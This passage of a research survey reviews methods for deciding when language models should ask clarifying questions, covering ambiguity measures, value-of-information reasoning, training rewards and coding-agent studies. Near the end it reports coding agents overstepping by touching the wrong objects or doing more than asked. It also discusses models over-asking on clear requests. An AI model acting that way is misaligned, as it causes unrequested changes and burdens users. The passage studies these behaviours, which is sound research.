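| "Portland"; the model knows both mayors | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| "Portland, Oregon"; the model is unsure which of two people is mayor | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
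| "Portland"; the model gives Oregon's mayor for both cities | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is correct in the first two rows. In the third, the request is as ambiguous as in the first, but the estimate is too low because the model lacks the relevant knowledge. The estimate can also be too high if a model gives different answers to two wordings of the same interpretation.

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, therefore leave out the answers. Their procedure has a model write clarifications, groups those that express the same interpretation, and computes the entropy over the groups. In one version, the model also estimates how likely each interpretation is, since "the ten-dollar bill" more often means the American bill than the Canadian or Australian one. They prove that this gives the same result as the older formula when each interpretation leads to exactly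 one answer and no two share an answer.

Nahum and colleagues compared the methods on trivia, questions about images, and requests that a model has to turn into database queries. They measured how often each method scored a randomly chosen ambiguous request higher than a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing would get 50 percent. The version with estimated probabilities averaged 63.3 percent, compared with 60.9 for the method of Hou and colleagues and 58.2 for asking the model how ambiguous the request was. On the database requests, the new method generated 196 tokens per request, while Hou and colleagues' method generated 5,073.

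The savings are more impressive than the accuracy, since at 63 percent the score still ranks a clear request above an ambiguous one more than a third of the time.

To decide whether to ask a clarifying question now, an assistant also has to check whether the interpretations of a request call for different responses. People can measure a building's height to its tip or to its highest occupied floor, and the same building may be tallest by both measures. A question about the tallest building then has two interpretations, but asking which one the user means wouldn't change the answer. Nahum and colleagues still count the question as ambiguous because the difference could matter later in the conversation.

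### Comparing several models

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses disagreement between models to detect unclear requests. Five language models from different developers each answer the same request once. The method groups the answers by meaning and treats the request as unclear if the entropy is at least 0.45 nats (about 0.65 bits). When four models agree and one differs, the entropy is 0.50 nats, so the test amounts to checking whether all five models agree.

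Another model reads the request and judges whether it lacks important information. If that judgment disagrees with the entropy test, a further model decides. The two disagreed on 52 percent of the requests that Yang and colleagues used to build training data, so they often measure different things.

Using several models flags many more requests as needing clarification than sampling one model repeatedly. In IN3, a set of vague task instructions in which 88 percent of requests need clarification, five models flagged 73 percent, while repeated samples from one model flagged 34 percent. But in CLAMBER, a general benchmark in which half the requests need clarification, the five models flagged 61 percent, which is too many. This may be because models can disagree about facts as well as about what a user means.

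Yang and colleagues mainly use this pipeline to produce about 10,000 training examples for one 8-billion-parameter model, which then decides on its own whether to ask. They also tested the pipeline by itself. The table shows how often each method decided correctly whether to ask. The first row is calculated from the share of requests in each test set that need clarification. ClariLM is an earlier model trained on about 120,000 examples.

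| Method | ClariLM test set | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 61.9% | 88.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no special training | 77.8% | 75.9% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, no special training | 76.9% | 84.3% | 57.8% |
| CLAIM pipeline, no training | 72.0% | 85.2% | 59.6% |
| ClariLM | 81.3% | 89.7% | 64.2% |
| Trained CLAIM model | 81.9% | 87.0% | 65.2% |

Without training, the pipeline did little better than a single strong model on two of the test sets and worse on the third. The trained model did about as well as ClariLM with far fewer examples. On IN3, even the trained model did slightly worse than always asking, but the difference was only one request out of 108.

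None of these methods accounts for the stakes. CLAIM's entropy test would give the same result for the Portland flight and the Portland forecast if the five models split the same way on both.

### Letting a model read its own answers

A developer can also put a model's sampled answers into its prompt and let it interpret the differences between them. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) generated ten answers, showed them to the same model, and told it to ask a clarifying question if they reflected different interpretations, decline if they contradicted each other on facts, and answer if they mostly agreed. They tested this on 1,832 AmbigQA questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing a user who had one particular meaning in mind.

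Accuracy rose for all six models tested. With the simplest prompt, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 40 to 64 percent, while similar instructions without the ten answers raised it only to 43 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the instructions alone raised accuracy from 59 to 67 percent, and the ten answers added at most 2 points more.

These figures leave out every question a model declined, and declining accounted for most of the Qwen3 models' improvement. So the ten answers helped those models mainly by showing when they lacked the facts. Baan and colleagues conclude that it is still difficult to distinguish when a model should ask from when it should decline.

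### Ambiguity that depends on the model

The right response may also depend on which answers a model knows. If a user asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes world ambiguity, which covers all the correct answers to a question, from model ambiguity, which covers only those a given model can supply.

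Their October 2026 method, CircleClar, estimates the second kind by going from an answer to a clarified question and back:

1. The model lists all plausible answers to the request, six times over, and the program merges the lists.
2. For each answer, the model writes a clarified question that should lead to it, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?"
3. The model answers that question ten times. The program keeps the original answer if it comes up more often than any other and in at least 60 percent of the attempts.

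If no answers remain, the assistant declines. If one remains, it gives that answer, and if several remain, it asks a question.

Tang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ambiguous AmbigQA questions, a hand-checked set of 100 questions, and 96 ambiguous database requests. They used two Qwen3 models, GPT-5.4-mini, and GPT-5.5. They compared it with Hou and colleagues' method, with sampling 50 answers, and with asking the model once to list every plausible answer. They scored each method with F1, which combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found.

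CircleClar had the highest F1 in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. On the hand-checked questions, it scored 74 with GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 64 for the method of Hou and colleagues. With GPT-5.5, it scored 69 and the older method scored 78. Tang and colleagues gave the older method an advantage by tuning its cutoff for the best F1 on each model and dataset. But their test of which answers a model "knew" probably favours CircleClar, because it uses repeated answering much as CircleClar does.

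CircleClar also did best overall at choosing whether to answer, ask or decline. In most cases, the method of Baan and colleagues did little better than always making the same choice.

Answering without asking when only one answer remains can be the wrong choice. Suppose half the users mean the 2016 *Jungle Book* film and half mean the older one, but the model knows only the 2016 cast. A correct answer is worth $g$, a wrong one $-l$, and "I don't know" 0. Answering at once is worth $(g-l)/2$. Asking first is worth $g/2 - c$, where $c$ is the loss from asking, because the model can tell users who mean the older film that it doesn't know. Asking is better when $l/2$ is greater than $c$. A wrong name in a trivia answer does little harm, but the same rule could be dangerous in medicine. CircleClar leaves out any interpretation that a model recognises but can't answer, even though an assistant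 with web search could look up the answer after asking.

While preparing their hand-checked set, Tang and colleagues also found errors in AmbigQA. For instance, it lists "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" as ambiguous only because annotators added different years. Results that depend on AmbigQA's labels, including those of Su and Cardie, therefore contain some noise from these errors.

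### Which question to ask

Once an assistant has a list of possible goals, it can compare questions by expected information gain. This is the entropy of its present belief $b$ minus the entropy it expects to remain after the reply $o$:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(b) - \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[H(b \mid o)\big]$$

Four equally likely goals have an entropy of 2 bits. A yes/no question that splits them two and two always leaves two goals, which have an entropy of 1 bit, so it gains 1 bit of information. A question that splits them one and three leaves a single goal, with zero entropy, a quarter of the time. Otherwise it leaves three goals, which have an entropy of 1.58 bits. The expected remaining entropy is 0.75 × 1.58, or 1.19 bits, so the question gains 0.81 bits.

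If four goals are equally likely, one question might split them two and two, and another might split them one and three. When every mistake is equally bad and the assistant can ask only once, the two questions are equally useful. After the even split, the assistant guesses between two goals and is right half the time. The uneven split identifies the goal a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves three to guess among, so the assistant is again right half the time overall. The even split is better only if the assistant can ask again. Two even splits always identify the goal, while starting with the uneven one gives a 75 percent chance of choosing correctly after the second question.

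When some mistakes are more serious than others, the question that provides more bits of information can be a much worse choice. Suppose a user wants a flight to Portland and four goals are equally likely: Oregon in the morning, Oregon in the afternoon, Oregon in the evening, or Maine in the evening. The right flight is worth 10, the right city at the wrong time 8, and the wrong city −20. The assistant has to book something, and asking subtracts 3 as before.

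| | Information gained | Expected worth of the booking | Worth after subtracting the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book an Oregon flight at once | none | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ask "Are you travelling in the evening?" | 1 bit | 2 | −1 |
| Ask "Oregon or Maine?" | 0.81 bits | 9 | 6 |

The question about the time removes more uncertainty, but if the user says yes, the assistant still has an even chance of booking the wrong city. The question about the city leaves only the departure time in doubt, which hardly matters. An assistant that maximises information gain would ask about the time, and one that uses the value of information would ask about the city.

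CLAIM chooses questions using a simplified form of information gain. DeepSeek-V3 writes three candidate questions and a simulated reply to each. The five models then answer the request again with the reply included, and the pipeline keeps the question whose reply reduced the entropy most. This selection step appears to help, since the share of a model's questions that addressed the right missing detail fell from 55 to 43 percent on the ClariLM test set when Yang and colleagues trained it on data made without the step.

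But expected information gain averages over all the replies a user might give, and CLAIM uses only one. For the uneven split above, a single reply reduces the entropy by either 2 bits or 0.42 bits, depending on the simulated user's goal, so chance would determine whether the question looks much better or much worse than the even split.

### Language models as one part of a Bayesian agent

Several researchers have used a language model for the tasks that are hard to program and other software to calculate the probabilities. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a precursor called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. The language model interviews a user with open questions, yes/no questions or borderline examples, then uses the conversation to predict what the user would want in new cases. This often worked better than prompts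 users had written themselves, and it raised considerations they hadn't thought of. But GATE doesn't calculate probabilities for what the user might want, so the model chooses its questions using judgment it learned in training.

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) added an explicit belief about the user's preferences. In its system, OPEN, the language model suggests features that might matter to a user, and a separate program keeps a probability distribution over how much each feature matters. The program chooses the comparison that would be most informative, and the language model turns it into an ordinary question. For a reader who likes tennis, the features might be match results and advice on technique, and the question might be which of two articles she would rather read. In user studies, OPEN did better than language models or Bayesian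 methods alone.

Cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS), which Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues introduced in 2024, is closer to an assistance game. It infers a person's goal from both her actions and her words. For each possible goal, a planner works out what the person and the assistant would do together. The language model then estimates how likely she would be to give her instruction if she had that plan in mind. In simplified form, the belief is

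$$b(\theta) \propto P_0(\theta)\; P(\text{actions} \mid \theta)\; P_{\text{LM}}(\text{instruction} \mid \text{plan for } \theta)$$

Suppose a person wants either the gem behind a red door or the gem behind a blue door, and both are equally likely. She takes a step that is twice as likely if she wants the red-door gem. She also says "pass me that key", which the language model gives five times the probability if she wants that gem, because the key nearest the assistant opens the red door. The odds are then 2 × 5, or ten to one, that she wants the red-door gem.

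CLIPS uses its belief about the user's goal to choose actions that keep the expected effort of reaching that goal low. In published tests in a game with locked doors and a simulated household, it was more accurate and more helpful than GPT-4V, and its inferences closely matched those of human judges. CLIPS does not choose questions, but the same belief could supply the probabilities for a value-of-information calculation.

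More recently, *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of elicitation to requests without a fixed meaning. Its system, AttriFy, handles descriptions such as "originality", which could refer to an essay's ideas, style or structure. AttriFy estimates how many reasonable interpretations a description allows and uses the estimate to decide when to ask. It then turns the clarified description into a short program that scores texts, so the user can see and change how the system interpreted "originality". This suits users who work out what they want only when they see results.

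### Where these methods break

If the user's goal isn't on the assistant's list, the assistant can choose its question well and still ask only about wrong goals. On the hand-checked questions, even with a strong model, GPT-5.5, CircleClar found only 68 percent of the answers the model could have given if told the interpretation. The later check only removes answers, so it can't recover the missing ones. A designer can reserve some probability for "something else" and let the user reply in their own words, but then has to decide how much to reserve.

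A good rule can produce a bad decision if its probabilities are badly calibrated. The earlier belief of 80 percent for Oregon assumed that people who want Maine type the bare name "Portland" 40 percent of the time. If a language model supplied that figure, as in CLIPS, but estimated it at 10 percent, the belief in Oregon would rise to 94 percent. That is above the 90 percent threshold for the flight, so the assistant would book without asking.

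All these methods also add computation. CLAIM's pipeline makes up to 25 model calls for an unclear request. If CircleClar finds three possible answers, it generates 39 responses before the assistant replies, plus the calls that group answers by meaning. Users with clear requests have to wait too, because the procedure has to run to determine whether a request is clear.

An agent can avoid some of this work by considering the stakes first. Asking is worthwhile only if $(1-p)(g+l)$ exceeds $c$, and $1-p$ is at most 1. So if $g+l$, the difference in value between a right and a wrong response, is less than $c$, the burden of a question, no amount of ambiguity justifies asking, and the agent doesn't need to measure it.

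## Training language models to ask

Developers can also train a model to decide when to ask. A clarifying question helps only by improving the answer that follows, so the difficulty is rewarding the question for that improvement.

*Assistance with Large Language Models* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2022), an early attempt to apply the assistance-game formalism directly to language models, describes a user who asks a question and an AI that may ask one back before answering. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate example exchanges instead of training it to maximise reward. The model learned to answer clear questions, ask about vague ones and use the replies, and it answered more accurately than a version that couldn't ask. But a model trained this way copies the decisions in its examples, and the training doesn't measure how much a question would help.

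### Scoring a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang and colleagues give each question the score of the answers that follow it. They used real Google searches that several annotators had answered, and treated each distinct answer as a different user. "Who is the highest paid football player?", for example, has one answer for a user who means soccer and another for a user who means American football. The training data comes from four steps:

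1. For each search, a model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. A user simulator replies to each question once for every user, knowing which answer that user expects.
3. A model answers again with the reply included. The question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected, and the direct answer's score is the share of users it satisfies.
4. The higher-scoring response becomes the preferred one in a DPO pair. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

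Asking "soccer or American football?" scores 1 if the model knows both players, while naming one player scores 0.5.

The table gives F1 on 1,960 test questions for three small base models. For the reward-model column, an existing reward model, trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single responses, ranked the same clarifying questions without access to any replies.

| Base model | Answers directly | Always asks: SFT only | Always asks: reward model | Always asks: simulated replies | Chooses whether to ask: simulated replies |
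|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 | 24.6 |

Simulating the replies improved F1 by 4 to 6 points over the reward model, so looking one turn ahead helps to pick good questions. This result doesn't show whether reward models score answers higher than questions, because the reward model was used only to compare questions with each other.

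The best models asked every time, including on the 788 test questions with a single answer. Asking improved their answers to those questions too, raising Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. But the simulated user knew the answer. Although the researchers threw out replies that contained it, the remaining replies could still include hints, which a real person asking a trivia question usually couldn't give.

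The models that could choose whether to ask did so 56 to 62 percent of the time. The paper doesn't report separate rates for clear and ambiguous questions, but its other figures imply that the Llama 2 version asked about roughly 58 percent of ambiguous questions and 53 percent of clear ones. Its choices matched the annotators' labels 54 percent of the time, while always asking would have matched them 60 percent of the time. But the training rewarded it for asking when a reply would help this particular model, not for matching people's labels. It was somewhat better than chance at recognising the clear questions it could already answer.

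### Scoring a whole conversation

Many tasks take more than one question and one reply. In *CollabLLM* (2025), Wu, Galley and colleagues score each response by what happens in the rest of the conversation. A simulated user has a goal $g$, such as a finished document, that the assistant can't see. After the assistant's response at turn $j$, the program samples several possible continuations $t^f$ of the conversation so far, $t_{1:j}$, and averages their scores:

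$$\text{MR}_j = \mathbb{E}_{t^f \sim P(\cdot \mid t_{1:j})}\left[R^*(t_{1:j},\, t^f \mid g)\right]$$

MR stands for "multiturn-aware reward". The conversation score $R^*$ combines a measure of how well the result meets the goal, a deduction for the amount of text, and a judge model's rating of the interaction. A question that adds nothing to the document can still earn a high score because the later turns go better.

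Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way. In simulated conversations about documents, code and mathematics, it performed tasks 18.5 percent better than the baselines on average. They also tested it with 201 people, which is stronger evidence than simulation alone. Satisfaction rose by 17.6 percent and time spent fell by 10.4 percent.

The deduction for text slightly penalizes each question. The rating of the interaction may have the opposite effect, because a judge that favors engaged assistants could reward a question the user didn't need.

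### Scoring the question itself

Scoring a question as soon as the model asks it takes less compute than sampling whole conversations. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way, with a two-part reward. The first part is for format. The model gets the full amount for writing some reasoning followed by a clarifying question, each inside the right markers, and less for writing only one of them. For the second part, Claude Sonnet 4 rates the question on qualities such as relevance, clarity and specificity.

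Neither part of the reward measures whether the user gets what they wanted, and a response without a question can't earn the full reward even when nothing is unclear. Acikgoz and colleagues had Claude write about 25,000 training dialogues from MultiWOZ, adding ambiguities that an assistant could resolve only by asking. Despite the reward's flaws, the trained model did well in simulated conversations about bookings. It completed 46.2 percent of tasks, up from 25.6 percent, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 28.8 percent. DPO reached 45.7 percent, too close to the reinforcement learning result to tell which method is better.

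The choice of data probably explains why this reward was good enough. If nearly every training dialogue needs a question, rewarding good questions is nearly the same as rewarding help. The two would differ on ordinary requests. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that the reward doesn't penalise unnecessary questions and that a model could learn to ask too many. Their main results don't show how often the model asks questions when a request is clear.

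Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, base the score on what the user meant. Their method, CIGAsk, uses PACIFIC, a dataset of questions about financial tables in which about 16 percent of requests lack a detail. In one, the user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" without giving the year, and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. GPT-4o plays the user and is given the intended year. A Qwen2.5 model receives separate rewards for the accuracy of its final answer, for each question it asks, and for the decision to ask.

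The reward for a question, counterfactual information gain, measures how much the user's reply helps a frozen copy of the model to predict the correct answer $y^*$:

$$\text{IG} = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{with the reply}) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{without the reply})$$

If the frozen model gives Portland, Oregon, a probability of 0.8 and the user's reply removes all doubt, asking "which Portland?" earns a reward of $\ln(1/0.8) = 0.22$ when the user wants Oregon and $\ln(1/0.2) = 1.61$ when the user wants Maine. The average is 0.50 nats, or 0.72 bits, which is the expected information gain calculated earlier. This reward too is therefore identical for the flight and the forecast. Training compares a question's score only with those of other questions tried on the same request, so this term teaches the model to ask better questions but not to ask more often.

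A separate bonus covers the decision to ask, using a label that marks each request as ambiguous or clear:

| | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Labelled clear | −0.3 | 0 |

If a model assigns probability $p$ to a request being ambiguous, asking has an expected bonus of $0.3p - 0.3(1-p)$, compared with $-0.3p$ for not asking. Asking is better when $p$ is above one third. The threshold would be one half if staying quiet on a clear request also earned 0.3, so leaving out that bonus, as Li and colleagues do, makes the model more likely to ask. The threshold does not depend on the consequences of a mistake.

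The next table shows how each part affected the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,952 PACIFIC requests.

| Training | F1 | Asked: ambiguous requests | Asked: clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| SFT | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| SFT, then answer reward only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer reward and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer reward and ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
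| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The third row is the most informative for the theory because it shows that a reward may not be enough to teach a model to ask, even if it makes asking optimal in principle. The reward for an accurate final answer should make asking worthwhile, especially since questions carry no penalty. Yet the model asked about fewer than one in ten ambiguous requests. One likely reason is that it almost never asked when reinforcement learning began, and training can reinforce only what a model tries.

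Li and colleagues also retrained two other models with the same recipe. One of them, Gemma 2 9B, reached an F1 of 0.774. An earlier method reached 0.726 with the same model, though the two papers tested their models differently.

### Charging for each question

An assistance-game agent gets no labels marking which requests are ambiguous, so it has to judge whether each question is worth the penalty for asking. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, built a training environment that works this way. A customer in a simulated shop refers to an item, for example by asking the size of "that jacket", and the assistant has a list of the items this could mean. The assistant gains 1 point for naming the right item, loses 1 for naming a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question. It may ask up to three questions about details such as brand, price or position, and a scripted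 customer always answers truthfully. By the formula given earlier, the assistant should stop asking once $(1-p) \times 2$ is below 0.1, which means it is more than 95 percent sure.

Without training or instructions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct asked a question in 52 percent of the cases that didn't need one and failed to ask in 74 percent of the cases that did. Its average reward was 0.486, lower than the 0.584 it earned when told always to answer at once. In a check on a smaller set, 234 of its 368 questions were offers, such as to add the item to the cart, and only 6 asked which item the customer meant.

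Khebour and Krishnaswamy then fine-tuned the model to imitate a program that knew the right item and always asked the most useful question. They used 54,405 single-turn examples from a pool of 29,635 cases. Fine-tuning alone raised the reward to 0.938. Further training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Li and colleagues also used, lowered it slightly to 0.926. In one of five runs, the model largely stopped asking second questions.

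The way GRPO scales rewards may be part of the reason. It compares several attempts at the same case by subtracting their average reward and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose two jackets remain, each equally likely to be right, and the model either asks again or names the first one. Guessing earns 0.1 more than asking if the first jacket is right and 1.9 less if it is wrong, so asking is better by 0.9 on average. But every attempt in a group has the same true item, so dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap of 0.1 count as much as the gap of 1.9. The two cases then cancel, and training does not favor asking.

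For the Portland flight, where guessing Oregon is right four times in five, the same scaling would favour guessing because it discards the stakes, much as a rater's pairwise comparison does. Subtracting the average without dividing would preserve the stakes. Guessing would then gain 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 from the users who want Oregon and lose 0.2 × 27 = 5.4 from those who want Maine, so training would correctly favour asking.

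Khebour and Krishnaswamy's own method, BACE, instead learns to estimate the value of asking and of answering. The fine-tuned model, now frozen, writes one possible question and one possible answer. A separate trained component estimates the total reward each would lead to and picks the one with the higher estimate. Its inputs include the items that the replies so far have not ruled out, which amounts to an explicit belief. BACE therefore makes the same decision as in an assistance game, but with learned estimates instead of exact values.

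BACE scored 0.940, hardly more than fine-tuning alone. Its advantage was in the hardest cases, of which there were only 48. In these it asked the right number of questions 83 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for fine-tuning and 35 percent for GRPO. BACE also has the practical advantage that its reinforcement learning stage needs only the result of each attempt, not a program that knows the best next step.

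However, the test of when to ask was easy. In a clear case, the list contained a single item, so its length alone showed that no question was needed. In over 99 percent of its decisions, BACE followed the rule of asking while more than one item remained. With two equally likely items and a question that separates them, that rule is right whenever the penalty for asking is below 1, so the experiment doesn't show that the model takes the penalty into account. A better test would vary the penalty. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-Play* (Berant et al., 2025) comes closer to this by making the penalty an input to the model, so that developers can adjust how readily it asks.

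### How close these methods are to assistance games

The table compares what each method does during training.

| | Goal hidden from the assistant | Reward depends on the true goal | Looks beyond one turn | Cost of a question | Human model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whatever it costs the person | A policy that depends on θ |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | One question and reply | Breaks ties only | A model trained on replies written by GPT-4 |
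| *CollabLLM* | Yes | Yes, plus a rating of the interaction | Yes | A deduction for text | A language model playing the user |
| Acikgoz and colleagues | Yes | No | Uses earlier turns, but scores each response by itself | None | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes, plus an ambiguity label | Up to three questions | A penalty if the request is labelled clear | GPT-4o, told what the user means |
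| Khebour and Krishnaswamy | Yes | Yes | Up to three questions | 0.1 each | A truthful script |

Khebour and Krishnaswamy's environment is a very small assistance game, although they don't call it one. *CollabLLM* is nearly an assistance game too, with much more realistic tasks. Apart from the extra rating, it resembles the scheme that Laidlaw and colleagues sketched for language models. Zhang and colleagues' method is an assistance game that ends after one exchange.

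Li and colleagues formulate their task as a POMDP whose hidden state is the user's intent, so it is an assistance POMDP until they add the ambiguity bonus. The bonus isn't part of the user's reward, because a question doesn't help a user with an ambiguous request if the assistant would have guessed right. Only SpeakRL's reward never refers to the user's goal. It rewards questions for their form and apparent quality.

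All of these methods simulate a human who follows a fixed rule, so none reproduces the teaching that distinguishes CIRL from earlier models.

### Asking when nothing is unclear

Training can turn a model that never asks into one that asks too often. The next table shows the rates for models that could choose whether to ask. The Llama 2 rates are the estimates worked out above.

| Model | Test | Asked: ambiguous requests | Asked: clear requests |
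|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | AmbigQA | about 58% | about 53% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5 3B | PACIFIC | 54% | 18% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | PACIFIC | 87% | 26% |
| Li and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | PACIFIC | 81% | 3% |
| Li and colleagues, Zephyr 7B | PACIFIC | 71% | 4% |
| Khebour and Krishnaswamy, Qwen2.5 7B | Shop items | over 99% | 0% |

Clear requests are far more common than ambiguous ones, so asking about 26 percent of them produces many unnecessary questions. If 16 percent of requests are ambiguous, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model asks a question in response to about 14 ambiguous requests and 22 clear ones in every hundred. Three in five of its questions therefore go to users whose requests were already clear, compared with about one in six for the Gemma model. The two models had the same training recipe, so over-asking isn't inherent in the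 method, although Li and colleagues ran each configuration only once and don't explain the difference.

They also tested the Qwen model on two sets of trivia questions it hadn't trained on. It asked for clarification on 5.6 percent of the questions in the first set and 9.4 percent in the second, NQ Open. They take this as evidence that it doesn't over-ask. But AmbigQA's questions come from NQ Open, and its annotators judged more than half of them ambiguous, so the 9.4 percent rate could equally mean that the model fails to ask about most ambiguous questions.

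Zhu, Zhang and colleagues developed GTAlign partly to correct over-asking. They have the model write out how each possible response would serve the user and itself, then choose one that is good for both, and they reward it for the joint result. This addresses a weakness in rewards for questions, which count what the assistant learns but not what the user had to do.

A model also has to learn when to stop asking. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) teaches this with pairs of medical interviews that differ only in the last question and answer. In one interview, the last answer raises the success rate of a separate diagnostic model by at least 50 percent, so the model should stop. In the other, the researchers substitute a less useful exchange that leaves the success rate below 30 percent, so the model should continue. GPT-4o writes an explanation for each decision, and the model learns to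 produce both the decision and the explanation.

Because the two interviews are equally long, the model can't learn to stop just because a conversation is long. Liu and colleagues report more accurate diagnoses and more efficient questioning than with other kinds of fine-tuning. The method trains the assistant to stop based on whether it has enough information, which is close to the value-of-information rule but doesn't account for how serious a wrong diagnosis would be.

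### Labels, simulated users and small models

The ambiguity bonus accounts for most of the questions CIGAsk asks, and it requires an ambiguity label for every training request. Most real conversations don't have these labels, and people disagree about what is ambiguous. Li and colleagues suggest estimating ambiguity from how much a model's sampled answers vary. That would remove the need for annotators, but the entropy measures described earlier often fail to distinguish an unclear request from a gap in the model's knowledge.

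It may be better to measure whether asking helps. Liu and colleagues base their labels on the diagnosis success rate, and Zhang and colleagues base theirs on the final answers. Zhang and colleagues also found that the first stage of their training didn't require human annotations. For all three base models, clarifying questions written to separate a model's own varied answers worked slightly better than questions written to separate the annotators' answers.

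Simulated users are a harder problem, because in nearly all of these methods they understand the question and answer it correctly. In the Portland example, one wrong reply in ten was enough to make asking about the flight no better than booking at once. A model trained only with reliable users will overestimate how much asking helps.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of the user simulator by replacing GPT-4o with smaller models. With a 7-billion-parameter simulator, the results hardly changed. With a 3-billion-parameter one, the trained model asked about only 46 percent of ambiguous requests, down from 87 percent, and its F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.677. In a manual check of eight cases, this simulator's reply matched the user's intent only once. An assistance-game agent would also ask less if people's replies were that unreliable, so the model may have learned behavior that suits the simulator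 but not real users. Suh and colleagues found that simulators fine-tuned on real messages train better assistants, but they didn't measure clarifying questions.

The models in the table of asking rates have between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues say they haven't tested their method on much larger ones. Larger models may have less to gain. In Acikgoz and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 44.1 percent of the bookings without any of this training, 2 points behind the small model that had it.

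## When coding agents stop and ask

Coding agents are language models that can run commands and edit files, often for many steps in a row. A coding agent that misreads a request may delete the wrong files or change a live server before anyone notices, whereas a chat assistant that does so usually produces text the user can ignore. An assistance-game agent would therefore ask more readily when coding than when chatting.

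### Claude Code in ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent asked for clarification more often as tasks became more complex. Users also interrupted it more often, but their interruptions increased more slowly than its questions.

Claude Code asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Secondary reports disagree about this figure because Anthropic described two different comparisons in nearly the same words. The body of the study compares hard tasks with easy ones, while the list of findings, reposted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, compares questions with human interruptions. Both could be true. Cosmic AI's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations*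 (2026) reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4 percent of turns and humans interrupted in 7.1 percent, but this is a software vendor's blog and Anthropic's text doesn't state those numbers.

The table shows the commonest reasons for each kind of stop.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
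| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13 percent of the agent's stops were about a vague request, though offering a choice between approaches can also reveal what the user wants. When the agent stops to ask for test results or passwords, it is missing facts it would lack whatever the user's goal was. Users also interrupted the agent to supply missing context, and in some of those cases the agent probably should have asked.

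Anthropic was measuring its own product. It used Claude to classify the sessions because its privacy rules prevented people from reading them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect the rates.

Complexity is also different from stakes. Writing a compiler is complex, but the user can throw away a bad one, while deleting a company's database takes one command and the stakes are high. Complex tasks leave more decisions open, so even an agent that ignored the stakes would have more to ask about on complex tasks than on simple ones.

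### Vague instructions for operations work

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 operations tasks, such as deleting old code branches or restarting a service. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared production system. For example, the clearest versions name one branch, while the vaguest use a phrase like "the old one" that could mean any of several.

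The agents worked in isolated containers with approval prompts switched off. After each run, a program checked what had changed. A run counted as overstepping if the agent touched the wrong object or did more than the task required, and as asking if the agent took no action and ended with a question the user could answer.

| Agent software and model | Asked | Acted correctly | Overstepped | Overstepped, as a share of runs with an action |
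|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% |
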